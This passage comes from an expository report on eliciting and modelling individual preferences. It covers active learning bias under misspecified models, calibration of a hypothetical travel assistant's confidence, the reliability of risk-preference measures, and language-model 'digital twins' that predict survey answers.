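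Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten posts that each user said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, so a larger pool might give a different result. Still, a feed can match what people ask for without clearly being better for them.

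### Predicting a choice and endorsing it

Booking a hotel usually takes more thought than scrolling through a feed, so a booking is better evidence of what someone wants than another minute of scrolling. If a traveller sleeps in a quiet room and then books it again at the same price, the second booking is stronger evidence than the first, because she knows from experience what she is buying.

Unprompted choices are the right test when the dispute is about prediction. If the assistant's forecasts are repeatedly wrong across many comparable bookings, the traveller's answers on a rating form can't show that the forecasts were accurate, although they may help explain the error.

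Her bookings alone can't show whether she would endorse her choices. She may book the cheap room above a bar on every trip, sleep badly and resolve each morning to pay for quiet next time. An assistant that predicts she will book the cheap room will be right every time, but it may still serve her badly if it lists such rooms first. Deciding which of her preferences it should act on is a separate matter and requires asking her, preferably after a stay, when she knows how she slept. Her answer will again commit her to nothing unless she can back it with an action, such as switching on a filter that hides rooms on busy roads. If she leaves that filter on when she next sees the prices, both her words and her behaviour will be evidence of what she wants.

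## Does confidence track accuracy outside the session?

A developer has to decide how confident a system must be before it acts. A travel assistant might book a room without asking when it is more than 90% confident that the traveller would want it, and ask first otherwise. That policy works only if the assistant's more confident forecasts are right more often, and about as often as its confidence implies.

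A narrower posterior is normally more accurate if one of the system's candidate descriptions of the user is right. But the posterior also narrows when none of them is right, and simulations show that adaptive questions can then make the system's predictions worse. There is much less evidence about how often this happens with real users.

### Where the posterior settles when the model is wrong

In 1966 the statistician R. H. Berk worked out what happens to a posterior when every candidate is wrong. As answers accumulate, nearly all the probability goes to the candidate closest to how the person really chooses. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

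D(θ) = Σ f(y) × ln [f(y) / P(y | θ)]

Here f(y) is the true probability of answer y, and P(y | θ) is its probability under candidate θ. The divergence measures how much worse θ forecasts the answers than the true probabilities would. It is zero only if the probabilities under θ match the true ones exactly.

Suppose a traveller picks the quiet room 65% of the time, but her assistant considers only the two types of traveller from the first illustration, quiet-first and price-first. After 100 questions she has picked the quiet room about 65 times and the cheap room about 35 times, so the assistant's odds that she is quiet-first are over a billion billion to one. It forecasts that she will pick the quiet room 80% of the time, which is 15 points too high. Another hundred questions would raise the odds further without changing the forecast.

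The divergence is an average over the questions the person answered, so changing the questions can change which candidate is closest. A system that chooses its own questions therefore influences which wrong answer it settles on.

### A straight line through a curve

Sloman and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who fits a straight line to a curve. The data follow y = x² plus noise, but the researcher's model is y = βx plus noise, and the researcher estimates the slope β. Asking a question means choosing x and observing y.

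For example, suppose x runs from 0 to 10 and every value is equally important to predict. If the researcher collects data evenly across the range, the best slope is 7.5, and the line's average squared error is 125. If she collects data only at x = 10, where y is about 100, the best slope is 10 and the error rises to 333. If she chose points by expected information gain, she would pick x = 10 every time, because a small change in the slope changes the prediction most there. With the correct model, y = βx², collecting all the data at x = 10 would do no harm.

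The width of the posterior gives no warning. For this one-parameter model, each observation changes the variance S of the slope as follows:

1/S_new = 1/S_old + x²/σ²

σ² is the amount of noise the researcher assumes. The answer, y, doesn't appear in the formula. It affects where the posterior is centred but has no effect on its width. The same is true of linear models with many coefficients, where a covariance matrix takes the place of S. As long as the noise is fixed in advance, confidence grows by the same amount whether or not the answers fit the model. Sloman and colleagues point out that a researcher could write out the whole sequence of optimal questions before seeing a single answer.

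If the noise variance is 0.5 and the researcher starts with almost no prior information, ten observations at x = 10 give the slope a standard deviation of about 0.02, compared with about 0.04 for ten observations spread evenly. The adaptive estimate, from the observations at x = 10, is almost twice as precise, but its slope is 10 when the best line has a slope of 7.5.

Estimating the noise from the data would not help here, because a line with a slope of 10 passes straight through the data at x = 10. It often helps in other cases, where a poor fit would widen the posterior. In most models of choice, including the assistant's, the width of the posterior does depend on the answers, so a surprising answer can widen it for a while. But the person won't give a surprising answer if none of the questions cover the region where the model fails.

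Sloman and colleagues call the damage active learning bias, and define it as

active learning bias = (expected loss after adaptive questions / expected loss of the best-fitting model) − 1

Both losses are measured over the whole range of cases the researcher wants to predict. With squared error as the loss, the bias in the illustration is 333/125 − 1, or about 1.67.

They then ran 1,000 simulated experiments with 100 observations each. When they fitted a straight line to data from a quadratic curve, omitting a necessary term, adaptive questions led to worse predictions than random ones. When they fitted a quadratic or a cubic, adaptive questions led to good predictions sooner than random ones. The cubic's unnecessary term did little harm because a cubic includes every quadratic as a special case.

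### Two hundred gambles

Their simulated preference task is closer to what an assistant does. Sloman and colleagues generated 200 gambles at random, each with a chance p of winning G dollars and otherwise a loss of L dollars. A simulated person either accepts a gamble or takes nothing. The system's model is a simple form of expected utility theory with one unknown number, α:

V = p × G^α − (1 − p) × L^α

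The person accepts with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−V)). The system starts by treating every α between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then asks 100 questions.

In half of the comparison the simulated people really followed this formula. Both ways of choosing questions then came close to the best possible predictions, and adaptive questions got there faster. In the other half they followed a version of prospect theory, which psychologists developed to describe risky choices more realistically. It gives losses extra weight, λ, and replaces each probability with a distorted one, w(p):

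V = w(p) × G^α − w(1 − p) × λ × L^α

The researchers drew λ between 1 and 2 and set the numbers so that no value of α could reproduce them. Over 1,000 simulations, adaptive questions produced systematically worse predictions for the 200 gambles than random questions did. The bias tended to be greater when the model fitted worse, though this relationship was weaker than in the regression experiments.

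The formulas suggest one way this can happen. For an even chance to win or lose $10, V is zero under expected utility theory whatever α is, so every candidate predicts that the person will accept half the time. A loss-averse person might accept only a third of the time (if λ is 1.5 and the other two numbers are 0.5). Asking her about this gamble several times would reveal the loss aversion that the model leaves out, but the question's expected information gain is zero because the candidates all make the same prediction.

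The bias shrank when the researchers assumed that people choose more randomly than they really did. In a linear version of the experiment, the improvement was nearly the same when they kept the original questions and changed only the assumed noise, so little of it came from changing the questions. Assuming more noise helped mainly by making the predictions less extreme. It also makes the system learn less from each answer, which is a waste if the original model was about right.

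A model with one adjustable number fails easily, and most real systems are more flexible. The DOSE method, for example, includes loss aversion and did well when its developers changed the utility curve. The simulation shows that the advantage of adaptive questioning can become a disadvantage, but not how often this happens.

### A traveller who refuses noisy rooms

Suppose a traveller never takes a room on a busy road and always takes the cheapest of the rest. Her assistant uses the earlier formula, value = w × quietness − price, which assumes a smooth trade-off between quietness and price.

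All the numbers in this illustration are invented. Rooms score 2 for quietness on a busy road, 4 on a side street and 6 on a courtyard. The weight w is equally likely at the start to be $5, $10, $20 or $40 per point. The assistant calculates the probability that she takes the quieter room as 1 / (1 + e^(−d/10)), where d is the difference in value in dollars.

The assistant first asks her to choose between a room on a busy road and a courtyard room for $60 more. Under its model, this question has an expected gain of 0.70 bits, compared with 0.43 bits for a choice between a side-street room and a courtyard room for $30 more. The candidates' forecasts differ more when the difference in quietness is larger, so the assistant prefers extreme comparisons for the same reason that the researcher with the straight line went to x = 10.

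She takes the courtyard room, then takes it twice more when the price difference is $120. After three questions, the assistant gives a weight of $40 a probability of 99.97%. Her answers don't look odd to the assistant, because someone with a weight of $40 would very probably have given all three. If the assistant also considered higher weights, more questions like these would raise its estimate further.

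Suppose somebody adds three questions that ask the traveller to choose between a courtyard room and a side-street room that costs $30 less. She takes the side street each time, and the assistant becomes 95% confident in a weight of $20. That is also wrong, because it implies that she would take a room on a busy road to save $58, which she would never do. No single weight describes her, and the assistant's estimate depends on which rooms it asked about.

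Suppose nobody adds those questions and the assistant keeps its estimate of $40. It then forecasts 100 later bookings, each between two rooms that differ by two points of quietness and $58. The model treats all these bookings as the same:

| Cheaper room | Quieter room | Bookings | Forecast for the quieter room | Times she takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy road | Side street | 68 | 90% | 68 |
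| Side street | Courtyard | 32 | 90% | 0 |

The assistant forecasts the quieter room with 90% confidence every time and is right 68% of the time.

### If-then rules in kidney allocation

People do use rules like this traveller's, especially when a choice involves a principle. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who use such rules to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Someone might give priority to patients over 50 and otherwise ignore age. They fitted linear weights to the simulated people's answers and compared choosing questions at random with two adaptive methods. For each setting, they simulated 50 people, asked between 5 and 50 questions, and tested the predictions on 1,000 further comparisons.

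When simulated people chose by if-then rules and each patient had many features, the better of the two adaptive methods was slightly ahead of random questions after 30 comparisons. With few features, both adaptive methods did about as well as random questions or worse. Adaptive questions kept their advantage for simulated people whose weight on one feature depended on another, such as caring more about a patient's dependants if the patient was young, when there were few such links. Leaving out features that people cared about lowered accuracy and narrowed the difference between the methods.

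Random mistakes had a different effect. The better adaptive method kept its advantage over random questions when people wavered between patients they valued about equally, but mostly lost it when their weights varied from one question to the next. A developer who knows only that users are inconsistent therefore can't tell whether adaptive questions are worth using.

These results are milder than those of Sloman and colleagues, since adaptive questions often did no worse than random ones. Keswani and colleagues also used a different measure. They counted how often the final model picked the right patient, and that model gave no probability for its choice. Their measure would not detect a model that picked the right option as often as before but was badly overconfident.

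### Asking about the choices that matter

In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) separate the sources of error more precisely. They compare three sets of predictions: the truth, the best the model could do, and what the model learned from its questions. If b is the best model's error in a given case, and e is the difference between what the model learned and the best it could do, then

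total squared error = average of b² + average of e² + 2 × average of (b × e)

In the straight-line illustration, 125 of the 333 is b², which no amount of data can remove while the model stays linear. The remaining 208 is e², which comes from asking only at x = 10. The last term is zero here, but in more complicated models it can be positive or negative, because the two kinds of error can add up or partly cancel. Tang and colleagues call these effects amplification and de-amplification.

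The R-IDeA method multiplies the expected information gain by two factors. One is higher when the questions asked so far resemble the cases the researcher wants to predict. The other is higher for questions where the current model's predictions differ from those of a rival model fitted to the same data, since the errors are likely to cancel there.

They tested R-IDeA on fitting a curve, locating the source of a signal and timing blood samples after a dose of a drug. In the main comparisons, where the model was wrong, R-IDeA predicted better than both random questions and standard adaptive questions in all three tasks. But some choices of its settings made it worse than random questions, and the researchers don't yet have a systematic way to choose them. When they made the model more seriously wrong in the curve-fitting task, R-IDeA's advantage over random questions shrank slightly.

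A method like this should help the traveller who refuses noisy rooms, because it would give the assistant a reason to ask about courtyards and side streets. But it requires the developer to know in advance what kinds of rooms she will choose between. None of the three tasks involved preferences or measured whether the model's stated probabilities were right.

Another approach changes how the system learns from each answer. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood in Bayes's rule with a more general measure of loss, and use the same measure to choose questions. The simplest version raises every likelihood to a power. With a power of one half, the original traveller's nine quiet choices and three cheap ones would give odds of 64 to 1 (98.5%) instead of 4,096 to 1 (99.98%). They mainly study a version that gives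 less weight to observations far from the model's predictions. It did about as well as the standard method when the model was right, and usually better when the data included outliers or the researchers had assumed the wrong kind of noise.

Discounting surprising answers makes sense if they come from a faulty instrument or a careless click. With the traveller who refuses noisy rooms, it could hide an error in the assistant's model. The first time she chooses a side-street room over a courtyard room, the model will have given that choice a very low probability, so the assistant would discount the best evidence it has that the model is wrong. More recently, *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats choosing questions and learning from the answers as one problem and plans for the worst case.

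### Measuring the confidence-accuracy gap

The confidence-accuracy gap is the difference between the probability an estimate gives its predictions and how often they come true. For the 100 bookings above, it is 90 − 68 = 22 percentage points. The 99.97% is the assistant's confidence in a weight, not in a booking, so it isn't used in this calculation.

A calibration curve extends this to forecasts at every level of confidence. The researcher groups forecasts by their stated probability, for example those near 60%, 75% and 90%, and plots how often each group came true. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. If the three groups came true 55%, 61% and 68% of the time, the system would be overconfident, but its confidence would still track its accuracy, because the more confident forecasts came true more often. A developer could correct the overconfidence with a table that replaces each stated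 90% with 68%. A flat curve would be worse, because the system's confidence would not help anyone tell which forecasts to trust.

The log score puts a price on misplaced confidence. Each forecast costs −ln(p), where p is the probability the system gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. On average, a forecaster does best by stating the true probability. For predictions stated at 90% that come true 68% of the time, the average loss is

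0.68 × −ln(0.9) + 0.32 × −ln(0.1) = 0.07 + 0.74 = 0.81 nats

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, as the bit is for logarithms to base 2. Calling every booking 50–50 would give an average log loss of −ln(0.5), or 0.69 nats. The assistant picks the right room 68% of the time, but its log loss is higher, at 0.81 nats, because log loss heavily penalizes the 32 misses it made at 90% confidence. Stating 68% each time would give 0.63 nats. The overconfidence therefore adds 0.18 nats, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the 90% forecast from the true rate of 68%.

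Berk's result implies that posteriors settle on the candidate with the lowest divergence, which is also the one with the lowest log loss on the questions asked. If the assistant could consider any weight and had learned from bookings like these 100, it would have settled on about $33 a point and forecast 68%. It would be well calibrated even though its model left out her rule against busy roads. An assistant whose model included her rules could be right every time, with a log loss of almost zero. A system's confidence can therefore match its accuracy even when its model captures very little about the user.

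Sloman and colleagues scored the gambles with log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Moderate confidence in the wrong option can also raise the loss, and only a calibration curve would separate the two causes. With real users, some of the gap may also come from measuring preferences in a different way, and a better formula would not remove that part.

### When a wrong model still predicts well

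All models of preferences leave something out, but many still make useful predictions. The assistant with the $40 weight, for example, would be right every time in a town where all the hotels are either on a busy road or on a courtyard. It would fail in a village where every street is quiet, because the choices there would expose an error that its model also had in the town.

Tang and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. They derive an upper limit on squared error in which the part due to the wrong model is multiplied by a ratio. For each kind of case, they divide its share of later use by its share of the questioning, and the ratio is the largest result. If choices between side streets and courtyards make up 32% of a traveller's bookings and 2% of her questions, the ratio is at least 16. If the assistant never asked about those choices, the limit provides no guarantee.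 The actual error can be far below the limit, so a high ratio is a reason to check the estimate but doesn't prove that it has failed.

A wrong model is therefore safest when later choices resemble the questions. The resemblance has to include how features go together, so the estimate for the traveller who treats price as a sign of quality works only where quiet rooms cost more. How the model is used also matters. A model that is right 68% of the time is useful for choosing which room to list first, since the traveller can pick another, but its 90% confidence doesn't justify letting it book for her.

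Some evidence suggests that simple linear weights predict real people's choices well. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked participants to compare possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or better survival after surgery. Their adaptive method needed about 40 questions per person. The researchers also gave language models the participants' answers and any explanations participants had given in their own words. None of the language-model methods predicted people's choices more accurately than the linear weights.

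That is a fair test of whether a richer description helps, and the explanations let people mention rules that a set of weights can't express. But the language models may have made poor use of the explanations, and the validation questions came straight after the others in the same format. If a participant had a rule that mattered only in cases the questions didn't cover, both methods would have missed it.

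### What studies of real users have measured

Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy requires a probability the system gave in advance and a later choice by the same person. Several studies with real participants come close. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) questioned online workers about priorities for treating COVID-19 patients, then looked at which of two recommended policies they preferred; about 20% were indifferent. This comparison tests whether the recommendations suit people, but not whether the system's confidence matched its accuracy. Zilberstein and colleagues tested predictions, but within the session.

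*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) comes closest because it followed people over time. More than 400 participants judged pairs of kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. For participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, the models' error rates rose over time. If such a model kept assigning the same probabilities to its predictions, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would have widened by as much as its error rate rose. But the finding concerns errors, not stated probabilities, and the later choices were responses to the same kind of question from the same researchers.

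None of these studies compares stated confidence with choices people later made for themselves. The evidence that confidence may not match accuracy outside the session therefore comes mostly from simulations and from mathematical results about models with wrong assumptions. These show that a mismatch is possible and that a narrow posterior doesn't reveal it, but not how large the mismatch is for people who use such systems.

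A company with a booking site could test fairly cheaply whether its assistant's confidence tracks accuracy outside the session. Before each booking, the assistant would store its probability for every room on offer, and the site would not use those probabilities to sort the rooms. The main difficulty is that each traveller makes few bookings. If a traveller takes the predicted room in only seven of ten bookings, a forecast of 90% could still be right, because a correct forecast would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time. Researchers would have to combine bookings from many users, and the combined calibration curve can look good even if the assistant is far too sure about some users and not sure enough about others. Drawing separate curves for groups defined in advance, such as users whose posteriors narrowed fastest, could reduce this problem.

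## Is disagreement between methods only noise? The evidence on risk preference

A few bookings are a noisy record of what a traveller wants, and so are a few answers, so chance alone might explain a disagreement between them. To check, researchers need to measure the same preference in the same people in several ways, and repeat each measurement to see how noisy it is. The best data of this kind concern risk preference, a person's willingness to take risks.

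Several professions measure risk preference, in different ways. Economists use behavioural tasks, in which they pay people to choose between gambles. Psychologists use propensity measures, which ask people to rate how willing they are to take risks. Financial firms do the same, because they must check this before they sell a client investments. Clinicians and epidemiologists use frequency measures, which ask how much people smoke, drink or gamble. Despite their name, behavioural tasks take place inside a study, so they are not out-of-session behaviour like a hotel booking. Long-running surveys have given some of these measures to the same people repeatedly, in some cases over 20 years.

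### How much noise can explain

Random errors lower the correlation between two measures, as in the earlier comparison of a dialogue with a booking record. This effect is called attenuation. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(reliability of A × reliability of B), where reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that doesn't come from random error. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the square root is the highest observed correlation to expect. With reliabilities of .61 and .25, this limit is about .39. Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root, so an observed correlation of .10 would imply a true one of about .26.

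The correction removes random error but not lasting habits, such as switching near the ends of a price list. A corrected correlation well below 1 therefore suggests that the results of two methods differ for some lasting reason, but it doesn't show which method is wrong.

### Thirty-nine measures of the same people

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spend a day in Basel or Berlin completing 39 measures of risk taking. These were 22 self-ratings, eight measures of how often people did risky things, and nine scores from behavioural tasks. In one task, people pumped up a simulated balloon, and their score was the number of pumps.

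Self-ratings correlated on average .06 with the tasks and .13 with reported frequency, while reported frequency and the tasks correlated .03. The tasks correlated only .08 with each other, compared with .20 among the self-ratings.

Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated the whole set. The average retest correlation was .68 for self-ratings, .65 for frequency measures and .46 for tasks. The tasks were noisier, but with a retest correlation of .46 they could still have correlated with the other measures much more strongly than .06 or .08. When Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures for unreliability, the correlations rose, but the gap between the tasks and the other two kinds of measure remained.

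They also fitted a statistical model with one general factor, a score for whatever the measures have in common. Its retest correlation was .85, higher than that of almost any single measure, so the study did find a stable trait. The factor explained much of the variation in several self-ratings and frequency measures, but little or none in the tasks.

The self-ratings might agree with each other only because people have a fixed and mistaken picture of themselves. Frey and colleagues doubt this, partly because research on impulsivity found that self-reports correlated about .5 with reports by people who knew the participants, while behavioural tasks correlated only about .1 with those reports. An acquaintance's report is much more independent of a self-rating than a second questionnaire is, so this is better evidence that self-ratings are accurate than agreement between two questionnaires.

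The same 1,507 people also completed six paid tasks that economists and psychologists commonly use, which gave very different estimates of their risk preferences. Compared with someone who maximises the average payoff, nobody was risk seeking in the balloon task, but 79% were in a card task. Only 13% of people fell on the same side of that benchmark in all six tasks, when chance would have produced about 9%. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) note in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* that the variation across tasks persisted after correcting for measurement error and people's skill with numbers.

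Some of the variation between tasks comes from their design. A menu of six gambles, for instance, can sort people into only six groups, so one mistaken choice can change a person's score a lot. *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Four Risk Elicitation Methods* used simulations to estimate how much design contributed to the differences between four tasks. Design explained part of the differences, but a large gap remained unexplained.

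### 358 measures and 579,114 people

Frey and colleagues studied young adults in two cities, and only 109 of them took the retest. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the raw data from 33 long-running surveys, which covered 579,114 respondents and 358 measures in 14 areas of life, including investment, driving and alcohol. They calculated 74,264 retest correlations and 65,432 correlations between different measures.

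Retest correlations usually fall as the gap between tests grows, because people change. Bagaïni and colleagues used a model that separates this gradual change from random error. They estimated an average reliability of .61 for self-ratings, .60 for frequency measures and .25 for behavioural tasks. The tasks were less reliable even than mood questionnaires. The reliability of frequency measures varied widely, from .91 for smoking to .18 for unethical behaviour.

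The average correlation between different measures was .17. Bagaïni and colleagues describe the correlations between categories as about .1 or lower, although the individual figures range from .02 to .15. The next table compares these figures with the averages from Frey and colleagues. The corrected values come from applying the attenuation formula to each study's averages.

| Pair of measures | Frey: observed | Frey: corrected | Bagaïni: observed | Bagaïni: corrected |
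|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two self-ratings | .20 | .29 | .41 | .67 |
| Two frequency measures | .18 | .28 | .21 | .35 |
| Two tasks | .08 | .17 | .20 | .80 |
| Self-rating and frequency | .13 | .20 | .06 | .10 |
| Self-rating and task | .06 | .11 | .15 | .38 |
| Frequency and task | .03 | .05 | .02 | .05 |

In both studies, correlations between categories stay below .4 after correction. They would all be close to 1 if noise were the whole explanation. In the survey data, self-ratings and frequency measures are the two most reliable categories, yet they correlate only .06. This is partly because many of the paired measures concern different things, such as willingness to take risks at work and the number of cigarettes smoked. Opportunity also matters, because someone without a car can't drive dangerously, however much she likes risk.

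The corrected values are only rough. Frey and colleagues corrected the correlation between every pair of measures, but did not base their general factor on the corrected figures because some correlations with unreliable tasks became too inflated. They cite earlier advice to correct only when both measures have a reliability of at least .7, and none of the averages here reaches that. When reliability is low, a small error in estimating it makes a large difference to the result. Bagaïni and colleagues put the reliability of the tasks between .17 and .34, so an observed correlation of .10 with self-ratings could imply a true correlation anywhere from .22 to .31, even if the other figures were exact. Reliability also varies widely between measures, which an average does not show. People answered both measures during the same wave of a survey, so a passing mood could affect both answers and make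 the methods seem to agree more than they do.

Bagaïni and colleagues also tested the noise explanation more directly, by examining which features predict how well two measures agree. Together, the features they considered explained 27.6% of the variation in agreement. Whether two measures concerned the same area of life explained 11.2%, and whether they belonged to the same category explained 7.5%. Reliability explained less than 1%. They conclude that there is little support for poor reliability as the main reason measures disagree.

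That conclusion is reasonable, but the figure of less than 1% is easy to misread. It is the share of the differences in correlation between pairs of measures that noise explains, not the share of the agreement that noise removes. Noise can lower every correlation without explaining why some are lower than others. If two tasks each have a reliability of .25, for example, noise removes three-quarters of the true correlation between them. Reliability also makes little difference when two measures have almost nothing in common, because it multiplies a true correlation that is already close to zero.

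### When correcting for noise makes a large difference

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, argue that researchers who ignore random error can mistake it for a discovery. They use repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology, with real money at stake. Their correction requires measuring each person at least twice by the same method. Because the random errors in the two measurements are unrelated, researchers can use each measurement to correct for the noise in the other.

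One study compared four methods of measuring risk preference in 819 students: an investment task, a menu of gambles, a price list and a general question about willingness to take risks. Correlations between the methods ranged from .13 to .47 before correction for measurement error and from .19 to .71 afterwards. The uncorrected figures therefore greatly understated how much the methods had in common.

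Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, used the same correction with 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people. Their study helps to reconcile the two sets of findings, because it included both paid tasks and self-ratings:

| Pairs of methods | Range before correction | Range after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two paid tasks | .20 to .45 | .30 to .88 |
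| Two self-ratings | .35 to .62 | .53 to .94 |
| A paid task and a self-rating | .09 to .26 | .11 to .39 |

Noise hid a good deal of agreement among the paid tasks, as Gillen and colleagues would expect, but much less between tasks and self-ratings, as Frey and colleagues would expect. Correcting for noise multiplies the observed correlation, so it can turn moderate agreement into strong agreement but adds little when the methods hardly agree.

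The choice of tasks also matters. Three of the four tasks in the Dutch study were price lists, and those in the long-running surveys all concerned financial matters such as investment and gambling. Frey and colleagues chose a more varied set that included balloons, cards and simulated traffic as well as lotteries. The only factor their tasks shared came from choices between lotteries. This may explain why the corrected correlation between two tasks is .80 in the survey data but only .17 in Frey and colleagues' data. Similar tasks seem to be noisy measures of roughly the same thing, while dissimilar tasks seem to measure different things. Some of the higher agreement between similar tasks may also be method variance, since two price lists can prompt the same response habits, which the correction doesn't remove.

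Bokern and colleagues also compared their measures with government records of participants' savings, investments, debts and self-employment, and with survey answers about handwashing and keeping a distance from others during the pandemic. Each self-rating was related to at least six of the seven kinds of behaviour, and no paid task was related to more than three. After correction, people who rated their willingness to take financial risks one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points more likely to own investments. The tasks predicted little even after correction, and the researchers found little evidence that this was because the tasks were harder to understand.

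These results complicate the view that unprompted choices should decide when methods disagree. They support testing an estimate against what people do in their own lives, but they also suggest that a small choice for real money can be a worse guide to those decisions than a self-rating with no money at stake. However, the comparison may make self-ratings look better than they are. Someone who already owns shares may call herself willing to take financial risks because she remembers buying them. Her answer would then partly report past behaviour, which is useful for prediction but doesn't show that a general taste for risk led her to buy.

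### Taking more risk and knowing it

If a person's scores differ from task to task because of slips, she shouldn't notice that she is taking more risk in some tasks than in others. Holzmeister and Stefan tested this with 198 students and four paid tasks. In one task, students chose how many of 100 boxes to collect at €0.50 each, knowing that one box hid a bomb that would destroy all their earnings if they collected it. After each task, the students saw their decision again and rated how risky it was.

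The students' risk preferences matched in fewer than half of the comparisons between two tasks, about as often as in simulated random choices. But they rated a decision as riskier when it implied a greater appetite for risk. Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that researchers should not be quick to call such behaviour inconsistent. The students may have wanted to take more risk with the boxes than with a price list, as we would expect if people build their preferences while answering.

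The ratings don't rule out choices made on a whim, because a student who picked a risky gamble on a whim would still see it on the screen afterwards and rate it as risky. Her rating would show that she understood the choice, but not that she would make it again. The researchers would have needed to repeat the tasks on another day to distinguish a lasting difference between tasks from a whim.

Holzmeister and Stefan also point out that no comparison of this kind can test one assumption alone. When two methods disagree, the person's preferences may have changed between measurements, or the methods may measure different preferences, and a researcher can conclude one only by assuming the other is false.

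### What this means for a model of one user

Suppose the traveller gives her assistant the same answers about hotel rooms six weeks later. Her estimate has passed a delayed retest, but it may still not predict her choices in another format. The general risk factor had a retest correlation of .85, yet it explained almost nothing about how the same people behaved in the tasks. A developer who wants to predict bookings therefore needs evidence from bookings, however stable the answers in conversation are.

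Agreement between measures may be unusually hard to get for risk preference, because a willingness to take risks could cover anything from smoking to buying shares. A taste for quiet hotel rooms is much narrower, so a person's answers and bookings may agree more closely. Bagaïni and colleagues found that covering the same area of life increased agreement between measures more than any other feature did. An assistant that has asked about hotels should therefore predict hotel choices more reliably than restaurant choices, even if its questions about both look alike.

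A failed prediction can also be weak evidence against an estimate. Suppose an assistant's estimates of travellers' taste for quiet have a reliability of .61, and a single booking measures exactly the same taste with a reliability of .25. The two would correlate at only .39. If scores follow a bell curve, a traveller whose estimate is one standard deviation above average would still book a noisier than average room 34% of the time, compared with 50% if the estimate had nothing to do with her bookings. One noisy room therefore raises the odds that the estimate is uninformative by a factor of only about 1.5.

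More bookings make the test stronger. If their random errors are unrelated, the average of n bookings has a reliability of

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one booking. Nine bookings raise it from .25 to .75, and the expected correlation with the estimate from .39 to .68. The same traveller's average room would then be noisier than average only 18% of the time, so that result would count against the estimate by almost 3 to 1. The bookings have to be separate enough for their errors to cancel. Nine nights in hotels chosen by her employer all contain the same error, and averaging them wouldn't remove it.

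Noise also becomes a less plausible explanation for a low correlation as bookings accumulate. If a developer averaged nine bookings for each of several thousand travellers, the correlation with the assistant's estimates might still be .10. The attenuation formula would then put the true correlation at about .15, which would mean that the estimates and the bookings were measuring largely different things.

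## How well can a model of one person predict answers it never asked for?

An assistant that has asked someone twelve questions about hotels has little basis for predicting anything else about them. Several research teams have tested how much better a system can do with far more information. They collect hours of answers from each of a thousand or more people, give a language model some of one person's answers, and have it predict that person's answers to questions they left out. Researchers call such a model of a real person a digital twin. The twin's predictions serve as the preference estimate, and the person's actual answers to the left-out questions are the check. These questions cover attitudes, personality and facts as well as preferences, so the results are only a rough guide to what an assistant could achieve.

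### Two hours of interview

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. Each spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which followed a script about their life and their views on society and added follow-up questions. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and living conditions, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

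The researchers gave a language model different amounts of information about each person and told it to answer as that person would. They removed the questions being predicted from the model's input, and dropped 27 survey questions from the test because interview questions came too close to them. In a 2026 revision, which uses a newer language model, they report these results:

| What the model knew | Survey answers matched | Correlation for personality | Error in economic games |
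|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | .73 | .27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | .83 | .28 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | .82 | .29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | .86 | .29 |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | .95 | .21 |

The error in the games is the average distance between the predicted and the actual choice on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two hours of conversation helped the model predict survey answers and personality scores, but not what people did with money in the games. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of .28, and no version of the twins clearly did better. People came much closer to their own earlier choices, so their choices were not just random. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. That would support the people who want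 unprompted choices to decide. But the model also tended to assume that players would maximise their earnings, so it may have misread useful clues in the interviews.

In their interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Some of these answers were facts. For instance, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. A small part of the conversation provided most of the benefit, since the model still matched 67.1% of answers after the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random. A conventional statistical model that used people's demographics and their other survey answers did as well as the best twins, at 72.6%. But it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the questions it was predicting, which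 the twins had not seen.

None of these tests checked predictions against choices people later made unprompted. People gave the interview and the first set of answers to the same researchers in the same phase of the study. The methods ranked in the same order when the researchers scored the twins against survey answers from two weeks later, so a passing mood probably doesn't explain the ranking. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations. The data collection and first analyses came before the company was founded, and the revision came after.

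### What 85% of a person's own consistency means

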